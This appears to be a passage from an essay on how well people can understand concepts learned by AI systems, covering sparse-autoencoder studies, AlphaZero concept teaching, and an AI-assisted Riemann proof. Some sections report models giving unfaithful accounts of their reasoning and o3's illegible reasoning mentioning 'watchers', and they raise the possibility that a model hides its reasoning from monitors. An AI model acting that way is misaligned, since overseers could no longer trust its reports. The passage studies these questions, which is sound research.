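In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) wanted a method that could pick out unknown traits in photographs of animals. They acknowledged that nobody can score unknown traits, so they tested whether the method would rediscover known ones without being given their names.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of an image model called DINOv3. For fish, they used about 56,000 photographs, then compared the features with experts' outlines of ten body parts in other photographs. Several features lined up well with parts such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. Parts that took up more of the photographs were easier to recover, and rare parts were substantially harder.

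The butterfly experiment came closer to real research. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved to look nearly identical, and biologists have spent decades working out how to tell them apart. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on about 24,800 images and ranked the features by how well each separated the two species. Their measure is the AUC rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1:

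selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

An expert on the butterflies then examined the top five features for each of three pairs of lookalikes. In all three pairs, the top feature was a known diagnostic trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. Between three and five of the top five features in each pair were known traits.

That is a good result for a method that had only the species labels. But any undiscovered trait would be among the remaining features, up to two in each top five. Those features may also be accidents of lighting or of how collectors pinned the specimens. In a test of rediscovery, new traits and accidents both count as misses. Beattie and colleagues say that they have validated an instrument and that discovery is future work.

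A method's score against known names estimates how well it finds things that people have already found, and those are likely to be easier to find than others. People tend to name what is common, visible and confined to one place, and the fish experiment suggests that the common things are also the easiest to recover. The method's success rate on unnamed concepts could be much lower, and further testing against the existing list would not reveal that.

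The choice of tools can also introduce circularity. Simon and Zou trained many autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose best features matched Swiss-Prot concepts most closely. Beattie and colleagues likewise chose among autoencoders by how well their features predicted known categories. This is a sensible way to get clean features, but it favours autoencoders that divide the model's activity into categories people already use. An autoencoder that found a better division that biologists hadn't thought of could be rejected.

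Medicine has an even more orderly vocabulary, with standard codes for conditions and procedures. Glyph, a method from November 2026, expresses a model's features as coded clinical concepts. Clinicians can recognise these at once, but a code list has no entry for a finding that nobody has made. Glyph would have to give a new feature the nearest code or a combination of several, and the result could look as tidy as a correct translation.

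Testing features on proteins that lack the relevant label partly avoids this problem. Simon and Zou found a feature that marks a pattern called a Nudix box. It responded strongly to one protein whose Swiss-Prot entry doesn't mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the pattern was there. The feature helped identify an omission in Swiss-Prot, but the missing pattern was a new instance of a known concept, and biologists could confirm it only because someone had already described a Nudix box.

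A better way to deal with a missing vocabulary is to test a feature against a measurement instead of a name. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of those features pointed to known stabilising parts, and others to uncharacterised candidates. Biochemists can alter a candidate and measure whether the melting temperature changes, even if the candidate has no name. The study still relied heavily on experts to interpret the features by hand.

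### Chess ideas without names

Teaching is another test that doesn't depend on names. If people improve at a task after studying a machine's concept, they have learned something, even if they can't say what. The best-known attempt, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), used a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found that AlphaZero's internal activity corresponds closely to many human chess concepts, although the program never saw a human game. The 2025 paper searched for the concepts that humans don't have.

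AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. The search leaves a record of the line of play the program preferred and of worse lines it considered. Schut and colleagues assumed that a plan is motivated by some concept, and that the concept is a direction v in the network's activity. Write z⁺(t) for the activity t moves into the preferred line and z⁻(t) for the activity at the same point in a worse one. They then searched for a direction with few non-zero entries such that

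v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) at every step t

So the concept is more present throughout the chosen plan than in the rejected one, or less present if the plan works by avoiding something. The researchers picked promising positions by finding those where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Any difference between those versions is something the program learned late in training.

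Most directions found this way are useless. Some represent ideas every player knows, and others fit only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. The researchers collected positions where the concept drove the choice of plan, and chose as the student a version that agreed with the full program on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved on that concept much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

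The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets of games through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passes the filter is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a human may still have thought of it, since players can know an idea and seldom use it.

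Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a written description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

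| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but given that average and those counts, the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence but a good deal weaker than the reported standard error implies.

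The study also had no human control group. Some student networks were trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles. The players may partly have learned that the right answer in this experiment was usually a strange move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with professionals, who already look for unobvious moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

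The players could follow AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess language once they had seen them. In one position, the natural move is a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further forward, provokes a pawn advance, and then retreats the bishop to the natural square. Several moves later it gives up its queen for two lesser pieces, which works only because that pawn has moved. In another position, a grandmaster explained clearly what a quiet queen move would prevent and protect, but called the pawn advance it prepares "not natural".

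The grandmasters did not name the concept that connected the plans. The researchers described it as using an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which is general enough to fit many chess games. They concede that the common element in their two main examples may not be obvious. Yet the grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. If the improvement is real, it shows the third grade of legibility without the first, as with the foresters who learned to pick out dying oaks but couldn't say how they did it.

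The study showed grandmasters only concepts that a weaker network had already learned, so it can't estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The filters rejected 97.6% of the candidates, but not all of those were impossible for people to learn, since the candidates included familiar ideas and quirks of single positions. The study does provide some evidence, from a small sample, that a concept without a name can sometimes be taught.

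### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues conclude from cases like this that people should coin words for any machine concepts they can't yet name. Chess players already use terms such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss a position without describing every piece, and the same should be possible for AlphaZero's ideas.

They think a new word has advantages over a long description. It can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". It also makes people less likely to assume that a model's version of "sentiment" matches the human one.

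Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with enough existing words, but they think such descriptions would be too cumbersome for practical communication. They also grant that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, so they propose choosing concepts just beyond what the learner knows, as the AlphaZero study did by recruiting champions. This is good teaching practice but offers little help with a concept far beyond what any learner knows.

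A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. In their experiments, the researchers added a made-up word and adjusted only its numbers until prompts using the word produced responses like those in a set of examples. They taught models words for a response of a certain length and for a varied response, and the words worked in prompts. They also made a word for a response the model itself rates as good, which is closer to a machine concept.

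Later work by Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim also had the model explain the new word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about these experiments, describes training a word on very terse, single-sentence answers and then asking the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which the researchers first took for a failure. But when they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", it gave a recipe of a few clipped words. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. Asking for "a lack answer" also worked to some extent on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

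The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. They now test descriptions by putting them back into the model to see whether they produce the same behaviour as the invented word. This can catch a description that merely sounds right, but "lack" passed, even though no person would have guessed from that word what the answers would be like. The test measures whether the model can use a description, whereas a test of legibility would require people to use it, for example by reading it and then picking out which of several answers the new word had produced.

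Longer descriptions had mixed success. The researchers trained a word on incorrect answers, then asked Gemma what the word meant. One reply described answers that completely fail to understand the question, which is fairly close. Another described cut-off sentences, missing words and random characters, which is a different kind of bad answer. The post gives no scores and says nobody yet knows when such descriptions work. They may work less well for concepts that don't affect word choice.

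Most of these experiments are also circular in the same way as the protein and butterfly studies. The researchers chose the training examples because they were short, varied or wrong, so they could recognize a good description. With an unfamiliar concept, they would have only the model's description and the plug-in test.

RumiFold gives a separate reason for caution about a model's explanations of its own answers. Its explanations may include a statement that a protein binds zinc at a particular amino acid. When Lu and colleagues erased the stored information about the amino acids cited, the same statement still appeared 93% of the time. The statement may well be true of the protein, but the model was not drawing it from the stored information about those amino acids.

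### No name, or no shared example

Lacking a word for a concept is a different problem from lacking examples of it. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which means a warm and sociable kind of cosiness. English has no exact equivalent, but a visitor to Amsterdam could learn the concept from a few evenings out. A person blind from birth has the word "mauve", but nobody can show them an instance of it. They can learn that mauve is a pale purple and that it was fashionable in the 1890s, but they can't use the concept to sort fabrics by colour.

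AlphaZero's concepts had no names, but the researchers could set up a board, show the right continuation and mark a player's next answer as right or wrong. In the butterfly study, researchers could show an expert the patch of wing that activated a feature. Protein researchers can highlight the amino acids that activate one.

These methods also tend to discard concepts with few examples. The AlphaZero researchers removed concepts that applied to only one position. Simon and Zou excluded features from their description experiment if they found fewer than 20 proteins that strongly activated them. Both procedures would exclude a concept that matters only once, in a situation nobody has seen before.

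The X-ray networks fall somewhere in between. Researchers had many correctly labelled images to use as examples of what the networks predicted, but examples help only if a person can perceive what they have in common. The networks still performed well on images that radiologists couldn't recognise as X-rays, so researchers couldn't point to examples of what the networks were responding to.

A superhuman general system could have many concepts with this problem. Yudkowsky's reflective concepts, which depend on the mind that holds them, would be especially hard to illustrate. A system could list the problems that suit each of its methods, but a person who lacks those methods may not see what the problems on each list have in common. Long plans are similarly hard to illustrate, because a strategy for a particular company may have only one instance, whereas a chess engine can generate thousands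 of positions that call for the same idea.

Inventing a word for a concept could help a little here, because people can then ask a language model for examples of it. That works for concepts that are visible in the text, such as terseness. It would be less useful for a concept the system uses to choose a company's supplier, since the output is just the supplier's name. Asking the system about its choice might reveal more, depending on how reliable its answers are.

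We therefore have much better evidence about concepts that lack names than about concepts that lack examples. Existing vocabulary made it far easier for researchers to name what scientific models had found, and there would often be no such vocabulary for a general system's new concepts. But the chess study suggests that people can learn concepts without names when they have good examples and a way to check their answers. No study here shows people learning a concept without good examples or a way to check their answers.

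## Who does the explaining, and with what motive

Explaining a network's concepts requires finding good examples and checking the answers. For the scientific predictors, people always did this, and they wanted to know the result, whether to learn about eyes, remove a signal from diagnostic software or sell a service. They could take as long as they liked, and the networks had no stake in their conclusions. That would change with a superhuman general system, which its developer might replace within months and which would have far more in it to explain. But the system could also talk, teach and do interpretability research, including research on itself.

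### Years of work by a few teams

Poplin and colleagues published the retinal result in 2018, and the five confirmed differences followed in 2023. The decisive features had still not been identified in 2026. The X-ray result dates from 2022, and researchers still disagree about whether the signal is anatomical. Work on Pleiades went faster, with a preprint in 2025 and a partial explanation from Goodfire in 2026.

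These intervals don't measure effort very well. A few teams did the retinal work, and none of them spent eight years on the network that scored 0.97. They trained their own networks or measured eyes directly. The question stayed the same, and a finding about eyes from 2023 is still useful in 2026. But a finding about how one general system weighs risks may not apply to its replacement unless the two share the concept.

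The amount to explain is also large. Kendiukhov extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer, a small model by current standards. A biologist who spent ten minutes on each would need about seven years of full-time work.

Time and interest are not enough without a working method, as the game of Go shows. In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan observed that players had learned from the programs' moves but apparently not from their internals. Researchers had already tried to visualise the networks by then.

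In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du found that a small set of components in Leela Zero's network is responsible for how the program judges ladders, which are zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first weeks, so this finding was new information about the program but not about Go.

Meanwhile, players kept learning from how the programs played rather than from their internals. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players' decisions improved markedly once superhuman programs existed. The programs' most famous weakness was also found through play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang,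 Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit the program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games.

The chess study with AlphaZero comes closest to what Filan was asking for, because its puzzles came from directions in the network's activity. Olah gives a more modest example in the discussion under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He says that even ordinary image models have features nobody anticipates until they have spent a lot of time on them, and that he learned a lot about telling dogs apart.

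### Learning from a model by talking to it

A language model could do some of the explaining itself. In June 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed "agentic interpretability", in which the model acts as a teacher in a long conversation. It offers explanations without waiting for the right question, and the person gradually comes to understand the model.

Kim and colleagues' main example is an imagined chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero that can speak. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The player could ask it questions, which the grandmasters in the real study could not do. Kim and colleagues call such examples hypothetical, and they ran no experiment.

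They do say how to score a learner. A concept is a function f that takes an input x, and perhaps the model's output y, and returns a value c. For instance, c might record whether the model would rate y as a good answer to x. After the conversation, the learner guesses the value for new cases, and the score is the share of guesses that match f(x, y). If nobody can query f, the fallback is to test whether the learner improves at some task, such as winning chess games.

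This is a sensible test of the third grade of legibility, teaching people to use a feature. It doesn't require a name for the concept, and learners can't pass just by feeling that they understand it.

A conversation covers only what comes up, so the understanding it gives is incomplete. Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with attempts to trace a model's mechanisms exhaustively, so that researchers could reliably detect something like deception. Even if a learner predicts 300 random cases without a mistake, the model could still depart from the learner's understanding in 1% of cases. At that rate, the chance of meeting no exceptions in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, 1% is 10,000 decisions.

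Conversations are also hard to compare because people with different backgrounds will have different ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for human learners to make testing cheaper. But "lack" worked between models as a word for terse answers, though a person would have learned nothing from it, so a model's success as a learner is weak evidence that people would succeed.

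### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

A good teacher can teach something false, and users' predictions may not reveal it. For example, a bank's model might give unstable income as its reason for rejecting loan applicants when it actually relies on their postcodes. If the two rules agree in 90 of 100 cases, a user who believes the explanation will predict those 90 decisions correctly and conclude that it is true, but will get the other ten wrong. The scoring method can expose a false explanation only if the tester includes cases where a rival explanation would lead to a different prediction. The tester has to think of that rival first, which is difficult when the concept is unfamiliar.

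A model doesn't need to be deceptive for this to happen. Kim and colleagues write that "Models do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who produce perfect sentences but can't explain the grammar. They propose that the person and the model work out the reasons together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and seeing what the model does.

Experiments from 2025 support their pessimism. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so anyone relying on the written reasoning would usually have missed the cause of the answer.

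*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum roughly, another works out the last digit, and the model combines the results. When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. This complicates Carlsmith's point about human text. Human writing may give a system human concepts, but it also supplies human explanations, which the system can produce whether or not they describe what it did.

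There is some evidence that language models have real self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and it rarely reported a concept when none had been inserted. That is much better than guessing, but still far too unreliable for auditing a system. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may do better. But RumiFold, a protein model from 2026, had the same trouble, since it mostly kept making the same statements about zinc after the information they cited was erased.

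Kim and colleagues propose a stronger check, which they compare to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery. Researchers would alter a model's internal activity while questioning it and see whether its account matched the change. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it didn't control. Lindsey's experiment is a simple version of this check with a cooperative model.

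### The strange vocabulary of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but parts of it can be hard to understand. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which included reasoning from OpenAI's o3. Much of it was ordinary English, but some passages repeated words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" where their ordinary meanings made no sense. The reasoning also mentioned "watchers", apparently whoever might be checking the model's work.

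These words may have acquired private meanings. Developers reward such models for correct answers and not for readable working, so a word's meaning could drift towards whatever use helps the model reach them. People might then learn the new meanings from context, as they would learn slang, since there are plenty of examples. Alternatively, the words may do nothing, and persist only because they happened to occur in successful attempts during training. A more worrying possibility is that the model uses them to hide its reasoning, though odd words would do this poorly because they attract attention.

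*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), a study of 14 reasoning models, tested whether unreadable reasoning helps models answer questions. When a model had to answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests the unreadable parts were useful. But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its more readable attempts were no less accurate than the others. Removing passages may also disrupt a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to what the passages meant. It is therefore still unclear whether unreadable reasoning helps, and the answer may differ from word to word.

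These models learned from human writing and still drifted away from it when training rewarded something else. This matters for a forecast because it shows that a system that can speak English won't necessarily keep thinking in English.

### A proof that computers have checked and people don't yet understand

Mathematics provided an unusually good test of explanation in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, the 1859 conjecture that the primes never stray too far from their expected distribution (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Its exact statement is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the primes deviate from the expected distribution.

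On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) records the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors, so the hypothesis is proved.

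Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would have been about 60,000 pages long. Reading the Lean code at ten seconds a line would take more than 23 years of full-time work.

Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and passed six checkers. At ten seconds a line, it would take about five weeks to read. Understanding it would take longer, but its length alone no longer makes that impossible.

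Some of the structure is already clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, reduces the argument to three steps:

1. A difficult piece of arithmetic shows that a certain sum over the primes up to x stays below about x^(1/2+9ε). The bound holds throughout a range of values from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as desired and ε as small as desired.
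2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would leave a trace in that sum which the bound rules out, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs zeros on one side of 1/2 with zeros on the other, so there are none below 1/2 either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods. The difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts (operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another). If x is a million, a chain would have about a thousand lifts.

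Mathematicians trying to explain the proof keep getting stuck on this first step. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also doesn't derive the crucial arithmetic bound. The Lean code proves what these accounts leave out. So people can see how the conclusion would follow from the estimate, and they know the estimate is true, but nobody has yet published an explanation of why it is true that a mathematician could read from start to finish.

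Mathematicians say something similar. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and leading advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In Xinhua's interview *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), the Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak called the Riemann hypothesis verified rather than proven. In his view, something becomes a theorem only when people can understand it, explain it and put it in a lecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but the prize rules require more than formal verification, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

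De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must by definition be shareable and intelligible and give people insight. This is partly an argument about what the word "proof" means. They also observe that human proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes, which readers repair using shared background knowledge. The Lean proof has no gaps, but readers can grasp little of it.

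Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. People who lack it can't work out which questions they need to ask, so they can't just get answers from mathematicians, or presumably from machines, and do without the reasons. The same would apply to a company that received excellent advice from a system it didn't understand.

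Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador is not a mathematician, but the published accounts fit this, since they describe the proof in established terms. Claude apparently combined known ideas on a scale nobody had attempted. If so, the proof was hard to follow because it was long and complex, not because its concepts were alien, and having a rich vocabulary to describe it didn't solve that. A commenter on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* summarised Olah's goal as turning a network into code that people can understand, even if it is as long as the Linux kernel. That might achieve little by itself, since the Lean proof was incomprehensible as a whole even though every line is precise and readable.

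The speed of the response is more encouraging. Within twelve days, mathematicians had a proof more than 200 times shorter, a map of its structure and two partial explanations. In the retinal case, researchers took five years to find five small differences. AI systems helped write at least the shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide.

The proof was a favorable case, however, because number theorists around the world wanted to understand it and a computer could confirm that the shorter version was correct. No comparable program can confirm that an English explanation of an AI system's business strategy is faithful to the strategy. Mathematicians could also study the proof without knowing anything about Claude, because they want to know why the theorem is true, not how the model found the argument. Even a complete explanation of the proof would not explain what happened inside the model.

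Motives also differed. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained that AI companies value technical validity over clarity and understanding. It also doubted that anyone could be certain the proof was correct. Computer checks have since answered that doubt, but the complaint about clarity is harder to dismiss. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results, all with Alpöge as an author, by how well people had digested them. One, on the Euler equations of fluid flow, came with a human-readable proof. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a broadly clear strategy but needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof, which came only as code, ranked last. Results differ in how much work people put into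 explaining them before announcing them, as well as in the difficulty of the problems.

Tao expected the proof to take some time to digest and thought it would help to have a human author to consult. But Alpöge said when he announced the proof that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics, which limits that help. If a discovery were fully automated, there might be nobody to ask except the system.

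### More help, and less reason to take it on trust

The record of scientific predictors probably understates how well people could understand any single concept that they choose to study and can test. Researchers working with those predictors had no assistant that could shorten an argument, draft a guide or design a hundred puzzles overnight. The Riemann proof is the best evidence that such help makes a difference, though that evidence comes from one field and covers only two weeks.

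The record of narrow scientific predictors is more likely to be too optimistic as a guide to how well people will understand a system's reasons for its own decisions. A retinal network could not offer a plausible false account of itself, and researchers had to get their evidence from eyes and experiments. People may accept a fluent system's account of itself without investigating further, especially if its developer is about to release another system.

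On balance, this difference should modestly raise the forecast that individual concepts will be legible, provided that people can check explanations without relying on the system. We should also expect people to understand less of a whole system before its developer replaces it.

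## How the differences should move a forecast

The evidence on training targets, vocabulary and explainers is mixed on whether the predictors' record is too pessimistic or too optimistic a guide to superhuman general systems. A difference between past cases and a new one can make the past cases less informative, or it can show that they mislead in a particular direction. These affect a forecast differently, so it would be a mistake to assume that the conflicting evidence cancels out and use the record unadjusted. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out much of the theory of how to handle such differences, mostly for drugs, poisons and social policy. Applying it to whether people will understand superhuman AI goes beyond what they wrote.

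### When past cases support a forecast

The insurer, who thinks of probabilities as frequencies, has to decide which group to put Alice in. Hájek argues that people with other ideas of probability face the same problem. Someone who treats probability as a degree of confidence, for example, still has to decide which facts about Alice should set that confidence. Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away once people accept that probabilities are always conditional on something. Alice's chance of dying given that she runs and her chance given that she has a heart condition are different quantities, and both can be correct. He concedes that this doesn't tell the insurer which one to act on.

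The same goes for AI. The probability that people can understand a concept might differ depending on whether it comes from a network that beats experts or from a descendant of a language model. To choose between those probabilities, a forecaster needs some reason to think that whatever produced the past outcomes will operate again.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out three requirements for a good scientific analogy, which Paul Bartha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The two cases must share observable properties. Those properties must be causally connected to the outcome in question. The new case must also not be known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the old one. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. By Hesse's standard that analogy failed when they discovered that the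 total amount of heat can change, because the theory of fluid flow depends on a constant total.

Bartha thinks Hesse's requirements are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because they attract electricity in the laboratory and he had listed twelve other properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and being attracted to points. Bartha also objects that nobody can say which differences are essential without knowing what the analogy is for.

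Bartha's test requires a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the old case. The new case must also have every feature on which that connection depends. Bartha calls a missing feature of this kind a critical disanalogy.

Counting similarities is not enough, because a difference can strengthen an argument from one case to another. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica than it is now. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. Likewise, if predictors had some feature that made them harder to understand, and general systems lacked it, that difference could make us more likely to understand the general systems.

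The predictors do badly on the first part of Bartha's test, which requires a clear connection, one that would explain why Goodfire got further with its Alzheimer's classifier than other researchers did with X-rays. Perhaps the classifier used a simpler concept, or Goodfire had better tools. With three cases and at least as many explanations, nobody can tell. We have good reason to suspect that training targets, vocabulary and explainers affected the results, but no experiment has separated their effects.

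Bartha notes that an analogy can show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, which is a more modest use than supplying a probability. The predictors certainly give reason to take seriously both the idea that people can learn something from a superhuman system and the idea that they will miss a lot. It is much more doubtful that three cases can support a particular probability.

Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) deals with a harder version of the problem, in which people can't examine the new case properly. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, goes through Steel's main example. Aflatoxins, a group of mould poisons, cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically test them on people, so they seemed to be stuck in a circle. To know whether rats or mice are the better guide, they would already have to know how the poisons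 work in people.

Researchers worked out whether rats or mice were the better model for humans by comparing the steps between aflatoxin exposure and cancer in each species. All three species process aflatoxins similarly at first. Mice then detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the product binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in a dish. The rat was therefore the better model. Steel advises looking hardest at the steps where the two cases are most likely to differ and where a difference would change the result.

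Legibility would involve roughly these steps: a model learns a concept in training, researchers locate it, they describe it or find examples of it, they check their account, and other people learn to use it. Nobody can yet examine a superhuman general system, but researchers can examine the closest substitute, today's general models. For instance, they can check whether broad training produces compact concepts.

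*Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), another review of Steel's book, points out that several mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so showing that a cause has the same effect in two populations doesn't establish that it works the same way in both. Similarly, people could understand a retina network and a general model equally well for unrelated reasons, and then success with one would be a poor guide to the other. Russo also describes the rival position of Francesco Guala, who treats every extrapolation as a hypothesis to test on the new population. That is sensible advice for an economist who can observe the real auction, but it offers little to someone who wants a forecast before the system exists.

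### Weakening the record and shifting it

Suppose that researchers have tried to explain 20 predictors and succeeded with 15. (These figures are invented, and so are the weights and shifts below.) A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, would give the next predictor a probability of

(1 + 15) / (2 + 20) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose that a predictor is only a tenth as informative about a general system as it is about another predictor. Medical statisticians handle this by counting each past case as a fraction of a case, a method that *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* describes for small trials in children. With a weight of w, the forecast is

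(1 + 15w) / (2 + 20w)

For w = 0.1, the 20 cases count as two, and the forecast is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The forecaster's uncertainty about the success rate grows much more than the forecast moves. Its standard deviation rises from 0.09 to 0.22.

Giving the record less weight moves a forecast back towards the forecaster's prior, whether that is higher or lower, as this comparison of three priors shows. The pessimist and the optimist each hold their prior as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases.

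| Forecaster | Prior alone | Record at full weight | Record at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Pessimist | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Discounting the record lowers two of these forecasts and raises the other. It also widens the gap between the pessimist and the optimist from 0.27 to 0.67. People who agree that retina networks provide little evidence about superhuman AI may therefore end up disagreeing more about it, because the record was the main thing keeping their forecasts close.

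The weight is hard to choose. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls this difficulty the major criticism of the method. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, a review of diet and body fat, an assessor who thought a study of adults was irrelevant to children could in effect give it no weight. Someone could treat the scientific predictors the same way, but would then have to base the forecast on other evidence, such as interpretability research on language models.

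A shift, by contrast, applies when the forecaster knows whether the past cases make the forecast too high or too low. Adding shifts to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is convenient because the result always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.73, for example, has log-odds of about 0.98. If the forecaster subtracts 1 for the lack of an established vocabulary, subtracts 0.5 for the lack of labels to check explanations against, and adds 0.75 for AI help with explaining, the log-odds fall by 0.75 to 0.23, which gives a forecast of about 0.56.

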